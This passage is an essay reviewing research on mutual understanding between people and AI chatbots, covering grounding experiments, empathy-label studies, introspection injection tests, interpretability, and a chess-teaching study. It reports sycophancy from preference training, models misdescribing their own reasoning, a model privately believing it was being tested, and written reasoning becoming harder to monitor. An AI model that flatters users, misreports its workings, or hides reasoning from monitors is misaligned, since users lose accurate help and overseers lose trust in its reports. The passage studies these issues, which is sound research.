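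Wang and colleagues do show that shared wording is poor evidence of common ground when one partner is a long-winded AI system. High accuracy is poor evidence too, because GPT-5 achieved it by describing everything in detail every time. Writing a long description takes a model little effort, so there may be no reason for it to shorten one. But a conversation takes effort from both partners, and the person still has to read all 58 words.

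OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 with stronger models, which may be much better at keeping track of 12 baskets. They won't necessarily be better at settling on short names with a partner, because the training that Vaduguru and colleagues used rewarded brevity directly.

### When a mistake passes for understanding

Researchers could see every wrong choice in the basket and tangram games, but in ordinary conversation the partners have to notice misunderstandings themselves. Microsoft's common-ground benchmark tests whether they do, using a puzzle in which one partner sees a pattern of four pieces and the other has to build it from a set of 24. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, 40 people each solved a series of four puzzles with GPT-4.1. In half of the pairs, the partner giving instructions could see the other's board.

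The pairs solved more puzzles when they shared a view of the board, but they didn't get better from one puzzle to the next. In earlier research, two people who couldn't share a view made up for it by asking and checking more. But the pairs with GPT-4.1 asked for clarification and repaired misunderstandings less when they couldn't share a view. When one person placed a piece and asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece.

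People did adapt to the model. GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by identification numbers, which it got from the game's software, and some people started typing instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0". This is a one-sided kind of pact. In another case, a person had to tell GPT-4.1 to rotate a cream-coloured piece, then tell it again in the next puzzle. In the benchmark, this counts as forgetting a repair. GPT-4.1 couldn't see the new pattern, so it couldn't know that the piece needed rotating again, but a good partner might have asked whether it did.

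*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) also used recordings from these puzzles to test newer models. Each model was given the conversation up to the point where a person asked for a piece, and its next action was recorded. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification 3.5% of the time, GPT-5 16.7% and GPT-5.5, the newest, 6.2%. The pattern seems to be similar in real conversations. According to Zeng and colleagues, an analysis of chat logs by Omar Shaikh and colleagues found that models initiated grounding far less often than people did, and that early failures to do so predicted later trouble.

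The models' confidence partly reflected how likely they were to be wrong. When the researchers asked them separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, they were less certain about vague instructions. But adding similar-looking pieces to the board hardly affected their certainty, even though it raised their error rate from 19% to 50%. For example, if there were two pink spirals, a model might pick the wrong one almost as confidently as the right one.

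To find out whether people would notice, Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded exchanges between a person giving instructions and GPT-4.1, and asked how they would respond to the model's latest move:

| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
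| The same, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt expressed when the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

People who saw only the original messages couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. GPT-4.1 often repeated the instruction. When told to place the pink piece, it would say it had placed the pink piece, which was true even if it had chosen the wrong pink piece. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's terms, the model was accepting every description without giving any evidence that it had understood.

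A precise description gave people something to check. Expressions of doubt helped further, but only when the researchers used the right answers to decide where to put them. When the expressions were placed according to the model's own uncertainty, people accepted more wrong moves and fewer correct ones.

Ruth should therefore be careful in interpreting the chatbot's replies to her reading of Herbert. If it replies that God has understood the person who prays, it has only repeated her words, which it could have done without understanding her. When it connects her reading with "Gods breath in man returning to his birth", it makes a claim she didn't make. If it had misunderstood her, the connection would probably have seemed odd, and she could have corrected it.

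### What they agreed last week

Weeks after a conversation, friends can still understand an expression from it like "the phone thing", but a chatbot often has only the notes it made at the time. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such notes preserve the difference between what an assistant proposed and what the user agreed to.

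In one of their examples, an AI assistant offers to turn down future sales pitches without asking. In one version of the conversation, the user accepts. In another, the user moves on to something else. Weeks later a sales pitch arrives, and the assistant should turn it down directly only in the first version. In the second, it should ask. The researchers constructed 160 scenarios of this kind and tested four models with several memory systems. A model scored only if it got both versions right:

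sensitivity = scenarios with both decisions right ÷ all scenarios tested

This prevents a model from doing well by always acting or always asking. A model that chose between the two by coin toss would have a sensitivity of 0.25. The highest score for any combination of model and memory system was 0.23, and models given the full text of the earlier conversations scored between 0.03 and 0.14. All four models tested were among their developers' smaller and cheaper ones, so the leading models might do better.

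Some of the errors came from the notes. Chen and colleagues also examined two complete personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two of the models. Of the ignored proposals that these assistants kept in memory, between 86% and 100% were recorded as confirmed information or as facts about the user. Better notes alone wouldn't have prevented all the errors. When the models had the full conversations, they made 71% of their errors despite having the evidence they needed.

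Stating what the user had accepted helped DeepSeek's model a great deal. With reasoning switched on, its sensitivity was 0.07 when the researchers gave it only a list of the assistant's proposals, and 0.73 when they added whether the user had accepted each one. Google's model stayed near zero even with this information. The researchers also built a ledger that records who proposed what, whether the other party accepted it and where it applies, and had the assistant check it before doing anything consequential. With the ledger and the full conversations, the sensitivity of DeepSeek's model went from 0.06 to 0.56.

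Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs help explain the assistants' mistake. They say that a listener normally accepts a description by letting the conversation continue, but this acceptance means only that the listener has understood. A user who moves on after an assistant offers to turn down sales pitches has probably understood the offer, so it is part of their common ground. That doesn't mean the user has agreed to it. Real conversations are often less clear than these scenarios. Chen and colleagues examined a collection of real chats and found that users ignored about 24% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41% without saying so, for instance by acting on them. In a further test, the models treated these two kinds of response much alike.

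Something similar could happen to an interpretation. Suppose the chatbot suggested that reading "Prayer (I)" every night was helping Ruth let go of her brother. She thought this was quite wrong, but she was tired and asked about the word "plummet" instead. On Thursday the chatbot might read in its notes that the poem is helping her let go, and treat its own guess as Ruth's view of her grief. She might not find out until it said something that only made sense if she had agreed. If the notes recorded that the chatbot had suggested this and Ruth hadn't responded to it, the chatbot would at least have a reason to ask her.

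## Does feeling understood by an AI system show that it understands?

A chatbot wrote to Ruth that she might be missing the one person she never had to explain herself to. Ruth felt understood, a friend reading the reply might have called it kind, and the guess was correct. Researchers measure these three things separately, by asking recipients how understood a reply makes them feel, asking observers how empathic it seems, or checking a guess about a person against that person's own report.

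The three results needn't agree. If Ruth had spent half her life explaining herself to her brother, the reply would have been wrong, but the friend would have found it just as kind. Ruth would have noticed that mistake, but she might not notice others. If the chatbot told her she is angry with the doctor because he was careless, she might feel thoroughly understood, even though he did nothing wrong and her anger comes more from having been helpless.

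### The same words with a different name on them

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), the study in which Bing Chat estimated people's emotions, Yin, Jia and Wakslak also measured how heard people felt. They had 501 people describe a complicated situation in their lives. Either Bing Chat or another participant wrote each person a reply, and the researchers kept the two kinds of reply to a similar length. They then told each person that either a human or Bing Chat had written the reply, but varied this label independently of the real author, so many of the labels were false. In the end, 456 people rated their replies from 1 to 7.

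A Korean-language statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reanalyses the study's public data and gives these average differences:

| What people rated | AI reply compared with human reply | AI label compared with human label |
|---|---|---|
| How heard they felt | +0.57 | −0.68 |
| How accurate the reply was | +0.69 | −0.32 |
| How well the responder understood them | +0.72 | −0.70 |
| How connected they felt to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 |

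AI wording raised ratings of feeling heard by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with human wording, and the AI label lowered them by about 0.5 compared with the human label. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so correctly labelled AI replies did about as well as correctly labelled human ones. But the human replies came from strangers who wrote once and couldn't ask questions, which is a low standard for comparison. The "feeling heard" score averaged six ratings, only one of which was about feeling understood. The others included how accepted and how cared for people felt.

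Two people in the data, both told that Bing Chat had written their replies, show that someone can feel fully heard even when the system judges their emotions less accurately. Bing Chat's estimates of the first person's emotions were off by an average of 0.8 points, and those of the second person's by 1.3 points. Yet the second person gave the reply the maximum score for feeling heard, while the first gave it 5.7. Two people are too few to establish a pattern.

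Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose between honestly labeled human and AI replies. In the first three of their four studies, people chose human replies 57% to 62% of the time but felt more heard by the AI replies. People in these studies only imagined the situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in the night, so they felt heard without having a real grief for the reply to be right about. When the human replies came from trained crisis responders and other writers selected for their empathy, the AI advantage shrank from 0.84 points to 0.21 on a seven-point scale.

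Observers seem to mind less than recipients do when a reply is labeled as AI-written. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, observers preferred AI replies even to those of crisis responders, including when they knew which were which. Observers can judge whether a reply is warm and well written, but they usually can't tell whether it is right about the person.

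Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, removed the difference in wording by using AI-written replies throughout and varying only the label. Their nine studies had 6,282 participants. In one study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while another participant or an AI system supposedly wrote a reply. People who believed a human had written the reply rated it 0.34 standard deviations more empathic than those who believed an AI system had. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this study with 272 people and a different model, and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations.

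These results are evidence against using people's feeling of being understood to measure understanding. Any understanding behind the replies was the same under both labels, so the difference in ratings must have come from what people believed about the writer.

### Cheap sympathy or prejudice?

People may have good reason to value a reply less when it comes from a machine. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, argues in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) that we can judge from someone's empathy how close they are to us and how committed they will be in future. If a friend sits up with Ruth until three in the morning, Ruth learns that the friend will probably still support her months later. A chatbot can produce the same sentences without making any sacrifice, so Ruth can't infer closeness or future commitment from them.

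Or people may simply be prejudiced against anything labelled "AI". Medical Xpress' *Artificial intelligence can help people feel heard, study finds* (2024) reports that people with positive attitudes to AI marked down responses labelled as AI less. Prejudice would explain this, but people who like AI may also be readier to believe that it cares about them, so the finding does little to show which explanation is right.

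Both explanations predict that the label will lower ratings. To separate them, researchers would have to vary how much trouble someone took independently of whether AI wrote the words. Suppose that everyone receives the same reply, but people hear different stories about where it came from:

- a person spent twenty minutes writing it;
- a person picked it from a menu in two seconds;
- an AI system produced it and nobody read it;
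- an AI system drafted it for a volunteer, who read the whole story, rejected several other drafts and asked to hear how things turned out.

If people discount replies that took little effort, the reply from the menu should do about as badly as the one nobody read, and the volunteer's reply should recover most of the loss. If they are prejudiced against AI, the volunteer's reply should do badly despite the effort behind it, while the reply from the menu should lose little.

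The existing evidence leans towards the discount. In Yin's data, the AI label lowered people's sense of connection about three times as much as it lowered their rating of the reply's accuracy. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. In Zhao's replication, the label had no statistically significant effect on how well the reply seemed to understand the person, but it affected how much the responder seemed to share their feelings and care. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments that varied how much effort people put in. In them, perceived human effort strongly predicted how empathic a reply seemed.

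Some findings fit less well. People know their own situation, so they should be able to judge whether a summary of it is accurate without knowing who wrote it. The small drop in perceived accuracy therefore looks more like prejudice. Wenger and colleagues also found that people thought *more* effort had gone into the AI replies, though they knew where the replies came from. They may have been judging effort by how detailed the replies were. And in Yin's data, the label took 0.70 points off people's sense that the responder understood them, much more than it took off perceived accuracy. Perhaps they felt, as Fuchs does, that understanding requires somebody there to do it. Neither explanation would establish whether they were right about that.

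### What people go by

The label is only one of the things that affect whether people feel understood. Liang and Banks (2025), in *On the Same Page*, asked 162 ChatGPT users to paste in part of a conversation that had gone well or badly, and to explain how they and ChatGPT seemed to understand the situation similarly and differently. They sorted the answers into eight themes. Users felt that ChatGPT shared their understanding when it:

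- grasped their words and intentions;
- worked towards the same goals in a similar way;
- kept to the thread of the conversation;
- gave a satisfying result;
- fitted its replies to the context.

The other three themes came up only when users described differences. They were ChatGPT's lack of humanlike abilities, its technical limitations and users' suspicion of its answers.

Some of these are good evidence of understanding. One user complained that ChatGPT answered questions literally and missed "the questions implied by the questions", so it failed to grasp what the person wanted to know. Another said that it hadn't checked whether its answer was complete, as human partners do to establish common ground. Satisfaction with the result is much weaker evidence. LOOK-UP would satisfy anyone who wanted to know how far a ball falls in three seconds. Liang and Banks argue that the perception of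 shared understanding probably matters more socially than whether the system has it. Their argument may help predict how people will behave, but it doesn't help determine whether the perception is correct.

People's expectations may also affect how understood they feel. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human stranger or an AI system, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute typed conversation. They analysed ratings from 944 people, all of whom knew whether their partner was a human or an AI system. People who had chosen the AI system and got it rated it as more empathic than people with human partners rated theirs. Those who had chosen a human but got the AI system did not. Yet when the researchers had a language model code the AI system's replies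 for empathy, it found no difference between the replies to these two groups.

People can also feel better after talking to a chatbot partly because they didn't expect it to understand them. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 people who discussed or imagined minor slights, such as a rude remark. People expected less empathy from AI than from humans, so AI support was more likely to exceed their expectations, which made it seem more effective. They were also less afraid that an AI system would think badly of them.

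### Training for approval

A chatbot's training can make these feelings even less reliable. In one common form of post-training, people compare two replies and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot's weights so that its replies get higher predicted scores. This procedure does not check whether a reply is right about the person who receives it.

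Suppose people pick the reply that takes their side six times out of ten. The second model will tend to score such replies higher, and training will push the chatbot towards them. Unless the second model can tell the cases apart, this will happen even in the four out of ten where the person would have preferred a different reply. The chatbot becomes more agreeable, and people who like being agreed with feel that it understands them.

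Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, measured how strong this preference is. In the study, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One version affirmed whatever the person thought, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

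The flattery came from the researchers' instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that training creates it. It does show what developers would reward if they trained a model on choices like these. The researchers also needed a second step to remove affirming language from the neutral version, because models already tend to flatter.

In another of their studies, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of the three versions over three weeks or had no AI system to talk to. Some of the topics were questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship, that a good friend might well object to. People felt more understood by the flattering version from the start, and the feeling grew over time. It also grew a little with the neutral version. But the researchers reset the system after every conversation, so these increases didn't come from it accumulating information about people.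 People may have become better at explaining themselves, or just more comfortable.

The feeling also did not bring the benefits that usually come with being understood by other people. Users of the flattering version felt no more understood by the people in their lives than users of the neutral one, and were no more intellectually humble. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Users of the neutral version felt more understood by other people than by the AI system by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points for users of the flattering version.

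Other studies of longer contact suggest that people warm to these systems. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, five days of friendly conversation led people to rate AI 0.74 standard deviations higher on empathy than five days of keeping a journal did, but they trusted it no more. Shi and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, and their preferences shifted from humans towards AI only when the conversations turned personal. But people don't necessarily get what they need from such conversations. *The impact of encouraging utterances* reports that, in a two-week experiment with 296 students, talking to another student reduced loneliness more than talking to a chatbot did.

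### How she is treated

An AI system's reply may do someone good without showing that the system understood them. Some researchers, though, think it is a mistake to look for something more real behind the feeling of being understood. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, asks how AI expressions of empathy make people feel and argues that these expressions could improve human welfare.

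A better argument is that being understood consists partly of how one is treated. Liang and Banks draw on a model by Gomes and colleagues in which shared understanding is something people do together, by exchanging ideas and negotiating what they mean, rather than a state they are in. *Feeling Heard*, a study of listening at work, gives this some support. Employees said a listener's attention was usually not enough to make them feel heard. They felt heard when the listener made a reasonable attempt to meet their needs, in some cases by coming back to them week after week. If a friend notices that Ruth doesn't want advice and stops giving it, that is already part of understanding her, and Ruth is noticing it when she feels understood.

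A chatbot can stop giving advice too, and people can value this even when they know they are talking to a machine. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 20-year-old man who had lost his father said he opened up more to ChatGPT because he didn't feel like a burden, although he felt that no real human was behind the messages. He seems to have been right that he wasn't a burden and that no human was writing to him.

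So the feeling can be more than a symptom, but only if the treatment suits the person. A flatterer suits the treatment to whatever the person has just said. If Ruth types that the doctor let her brother die, a flattering chatbot will agree. A reply that suited her better might say how terrible it must have been to stand there unable to help, without mentioning the doctor. She might well feel less understood at first. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people at the end of each session how understood they felt, and at that point a reply like that could easily have scored worse than the flattery.

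## Do people understand AI systems in return?

When Ruth typed in her reading of "Prayer (I)", her chatbot connected it with the phrase about God's breath. Ruth doesn't know whether the chatbot grasped how the poem fits together, reproduced a connection that some critic had made, or found support for her reading because its training rewarded agreement. For the understanding to be mutual, she also has to understand the chatbot's view of the poem, and she might not, even if it understood her perfectly.

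To understand her chatbot, Ruth could start with how it will act. After a few weeks she can probably predict that it will offer several interpretations where a friend would offer one, and that it will back down if she objects. She also needs to know what its words convey. If a friend writes "I've been thinking about your brother," Ruth learns something about the friend's week. A chatbot like hers normally does no processing between her messages, so the same sentence from it would be a pleasantry at best.

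Knowing why the chatbot says what it does is harder than predicting what it will say. Ruth may correctly predict that it will give way without knowing whether it responds to her reasons or only to her displeasure. If she doesn't know, she can't tell what it will do when she objects for a bad reason. People aren't always good at prediction either. In the puzzle experiments, people who saw only GPT-4.1's messages accepted its wrong moves about as often as its correct ones.

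### What she is talking to

It's unclear what Ruth would be understanding. It could be the trained model, which may be answering thousands of other people at the same time, or just this one conversation, or the helpful character that appears in the replies.

In "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers asks what a chatbot's user is talking to. He suggests crediting a chatbot with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" if its behaviour makes sense in those terms, whether or not it is conscious. The trained model seems a poor candidate for what Ruth is talking to. It may agree with her about Herbert's ending while defending the opposite reading to a student elsewhere, so the model as a whole has no single view for her to understand. The computer is also a poor candidate, since a company may process her successive messages on different machines. Chalmers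 favours something closer to the conversation, a thread of processing held together by the record of the exchange.

If he is right, an understanding between Ruth and her partner may last only as long as the thread. When she opens a new conversation on Thursday, she meets a new partner with the old one's notes. We could say the old partner partly survives if the notes are good enough.

In "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds instead recommend thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I've thought of something" has normally chosen an object, but a chatbot may say this without having chosen one, and its answers only have to be consistent with its earlier ones. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different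 object that also fits its answers.

On this account, Ruth could understand the character much as she understands Hamlet, and her understanding could outlast any one conversation. It might survive a change of model if the developers kept the character the same. But the character may have no view on a matter, such as which of Herbert's poems it likes best, until Ruth asks and the model produces one. A friend might also make up their mind while answering. A model that reasons at length before it replies could write down its choice first and keep to it.

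Developers also shape the character. Anthropic's *Alignment* page says that the company's researchers try to implement an ideal "assistant" persona for its models. So Ruth's knowledge of how her chatbot tends to behave may carry over from week to week, until the company changes the persona.

### Asking it why

Ruth could ask the chatbot why it thought of God's breath, and it would give her a sensible explanation. People also give sensible explanations for their own thoughts and choices, and they are often wrong. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but said they chose it for its quality.

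Language models can make the same kind of mistake. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

To test a self-report properly, researchers need to know what was going on inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by planting something there. He ran the experiments at Anthropic in 2025:

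1. He asked a model to tell him about a word, such as "dust", and recorded its internal activity just before it answered.
2. He subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern specific to dust.
3. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
4. On some trials, he added the pattern to the model's activity while it processed the question and answered.

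In symbols, the last step replaces the activity *h* at one layer of the network with

h′ = h + αv

where *v* is the pattern and α is the strength of the injection. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before using the word, because otherwise it could have noticed itself talking about dust and worked out the rest.

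Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the tests, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. When nothing had been injected, none of the publicly released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

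Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to what Ruth wants to know. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for bread into the model's internal activity before that point, it tended to accept the word as intentional. So the model's account of its intentions depended partly on its earlier internal activity, not just on rereading the conversation, but the intention it claimed was one Lindsey had planted.

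### Noticing that something is odd

Researchers soon tried these experiments on models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most sensitive layer, Qwen detected an injection in 53.9% of the trials with usable answers. But it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer, and 74.8% of its wrong guesses were "apple". If Qwen could tell what had been injected, we would expect even its wrong guesses to be related to the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models notice that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

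Even Qwen's reports of noticing injected thoughts need some caution. At one of the better settings, it also reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the two abilities to largely separate processes inside the model. Its results also bear on which entity is reporting. Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. In another model, with versions available from each stage of training, the ability to tell the difference first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Gemma detected injections best when it answered as the assistant and less well when it answered as the user. When it was asked to write the exchange as a story, it made things up. The ability therefore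 seems to develop in the training that produces the assistant character, though it isn't confined to that character.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that this is introspection in a strong sense. In Lindsey's design, a model could answer correctly by detecting anything unusual, because the injection was the only unusual event. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish prompting from injection. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter those models' internal activity.

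They also point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some measure of its activity passed a threshold. Its reports might be reliable, but it would understand itself no better than a smoke alarm does. Lindsey accepts part of this. He requires a model to represent its own state as a state, not just be affected by it, and he says his experiments give only indirect evidence that it does.

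Ruth could still learn something from a smoke alarm if it were reliable and she knew what set it off. Her bigger problem is that these reports cover so little. Noticing a planted "bread" one time in five doesn't show that a chatbot knows why it brought up a line of Herbert's in its reply to her. The newest and most capable models did best in Lindsey's tests, so current ones may do better, but among the other models he found no strong link between capability and performance. For now, she should treat the chatbot's explanation as a guess about itself. If it says that the word "returning" suggested the connection, she could paste the poem without that word into a new conversation and see whether the chatbot still makes the connection.

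Models may also register more than they report. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen and Llama denied detecting an injection, "yes" had often become 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" in the middle layers, compared with trials without an injection. The later layers then suppressed this increase. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a similar weakening in the final layers of three open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the internal pattern that leads Gemma to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The paper suggests that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts. If so, a chatbot may be repeating something it learned to say when it tells Ruth that it has no inner states, or that it has them.

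### Reading its activity

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity without relying on its answers. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to explain models completely by breaking them down into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete explanation has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team now prioritizes work that could help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change of direction a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

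Some researchers are more hopeful about the original aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues as a working hypothesis that most of a network's individual neurons are understandable, and that the field misread the early evidence against this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons usually detect harmful text better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained for the purpose.

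Even a complete account might not give Ruth what she wants. She understands her friends without knowing anything about their neurons, and she couldn't use a description of billions of weights unless someone summarised it. A translation into ordinary language is much closer to what she needs.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator of this kind, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a snapshot of the model's activity into a written description, and the other reconstructs the snapshot from that description alone. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction as close as possible, reasoning that a description good enough to rebuild the activity must contain much of the information in it.

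Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers supported this finding with other methods. The descriptions can also reveal what a model has inferred about a user, such as their occupation. They could show Ruth the chatbot's idea of her, its metaperspective in Laing's terms, without her having to ask for it. If a description presented her as a grieving user who wanted reassurance, she would have some reason to discount the chatbot's praise of her reading.

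Nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being true or even readable. Two copies of a model could in principle settle on phrases that help with the reconstruction but mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions do become more informative during training. They have also released translators for some open models, but people using an ordinary commercial chatbot can't see its internal activity.

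Ruth may be able to read the reasoning that some models write before they answer, or a summary of it. Lindsey warns that this text is becoming less informative because models do more of the work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

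### What the grandmasters learned

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether people can go beyond finding out what a system is doing and learn to see something as it does. They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns behind its plans. They kept the patterns that were more typical of its games than of human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. They then chose chess positions that illustrated each pattern and gave them to four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, among the best players in the world.

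Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same positions, with no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas. The percentages are the study's, and the counts follow from the 12 or 16 puzzles that each player had at each stage:

| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before | Matched it after |
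|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's moves and 24 of 52 afterwards. All four improved, but one solved only one more puzzle than before. Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and they acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from practice or from easier positions.

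The players' comments are better evidence that they understood something. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to that same square. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker, and in one variation this lets White give up the queen and still come out ahead. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained what was wrong with the pawn's new position. The same player had at first solved none of the four puzzles on this idea, and later solved two of four new ones.

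The scores may also underestimate what the players learned. In the final round, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as wrong. Schut and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. But a player who can say what AlphaZero would do, and why, understands its choice even if they prefer their own move. The test measured whether players agreed with AlphaZero, and asking them to predict its move would have tested their understanding better.

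The study still gives some reason to think that people can learn to see a problem in a way that no person taught them. This is easier in chess than it would be in poetry, because a player can check a plan by working through the moves. The understanding also went only one way, since AlphaZero had no information about who was studying its games or what they found difficult.

### Each building a model of the other

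Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, proposes with Hewitt and colleagues that a language model should actively help people understand it through conversation (*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, 2025). It would build a mental model of the user, including what they know and where they are confused, and use this to help the user build a better mental model of the AI. A mental model is an internal representation that one can reason with, and it can be as simple as remembering that someone has never heard of gravitational waves.

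In one of their imagined examples, a version of AlphaZero that could talk would find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play. It would then introduce a new idea in small steps, set puzzles to find gaps in the player's understanding, and answer questions. A good chess teacher does the same, whereas the real AlphaZero produced lists of moves without any of this teaching.

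Kim and colleagues suggest testing the person's side by having them predict new cases. Suppose a model rates answers as good or bad, and a person has talked with it about what it likes. The person then sees an answer *y* to a question *x* and guesses the model's rating, ĉ. The researcher compares this with the rating the model actually gives:

c = f(x, y)

If the model had revealed a preference for flowery language, the person should now be able to predict how it will rate answers they hadn't discussed. Ruth could try a similar test by writing down what she expects the chatbot to say about another of Herbert's poems before she asks. She would have to choose a question that chatbots might answer differently, since anyone could predict that it will call the poem moving.

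The proposal is a plan for research, and it acknowledges several limits. Conversation may miss important parts of a model's behaviour, so the proposal recommends inspecting the model's internals when the stakes are high, especially if the model might be deceptive. It also notes that models often don't know why they do well or badly, which fits the experiments on self-reports. Results are hard to repeat because two people will have different conversations with the same model. Researchers also can't measure a mental model directly, only what it enables someone to do.

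A system can also use information about someone for purposes other than helping them understand it. A chatbot that has inferred what Ruth believes about Herbert can use this to explain where its own reading differs, or to agree with her more convincingly. Kim and colleagues mention that a model's picture of its user may affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. Ruth would have better reason to think the chatbot was helping her understand it if it sometimes included information that made its replies less flattering, for example that it would probably have found a phrase to support the opposite reading too.

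## What test could tell shared understanding from accurate description?

Ruth's chatbot could probably pass for a human in Turing's test of typed conversation if its developers wanted it to. Turing adapted the test from a game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often when a machine took the man's place.

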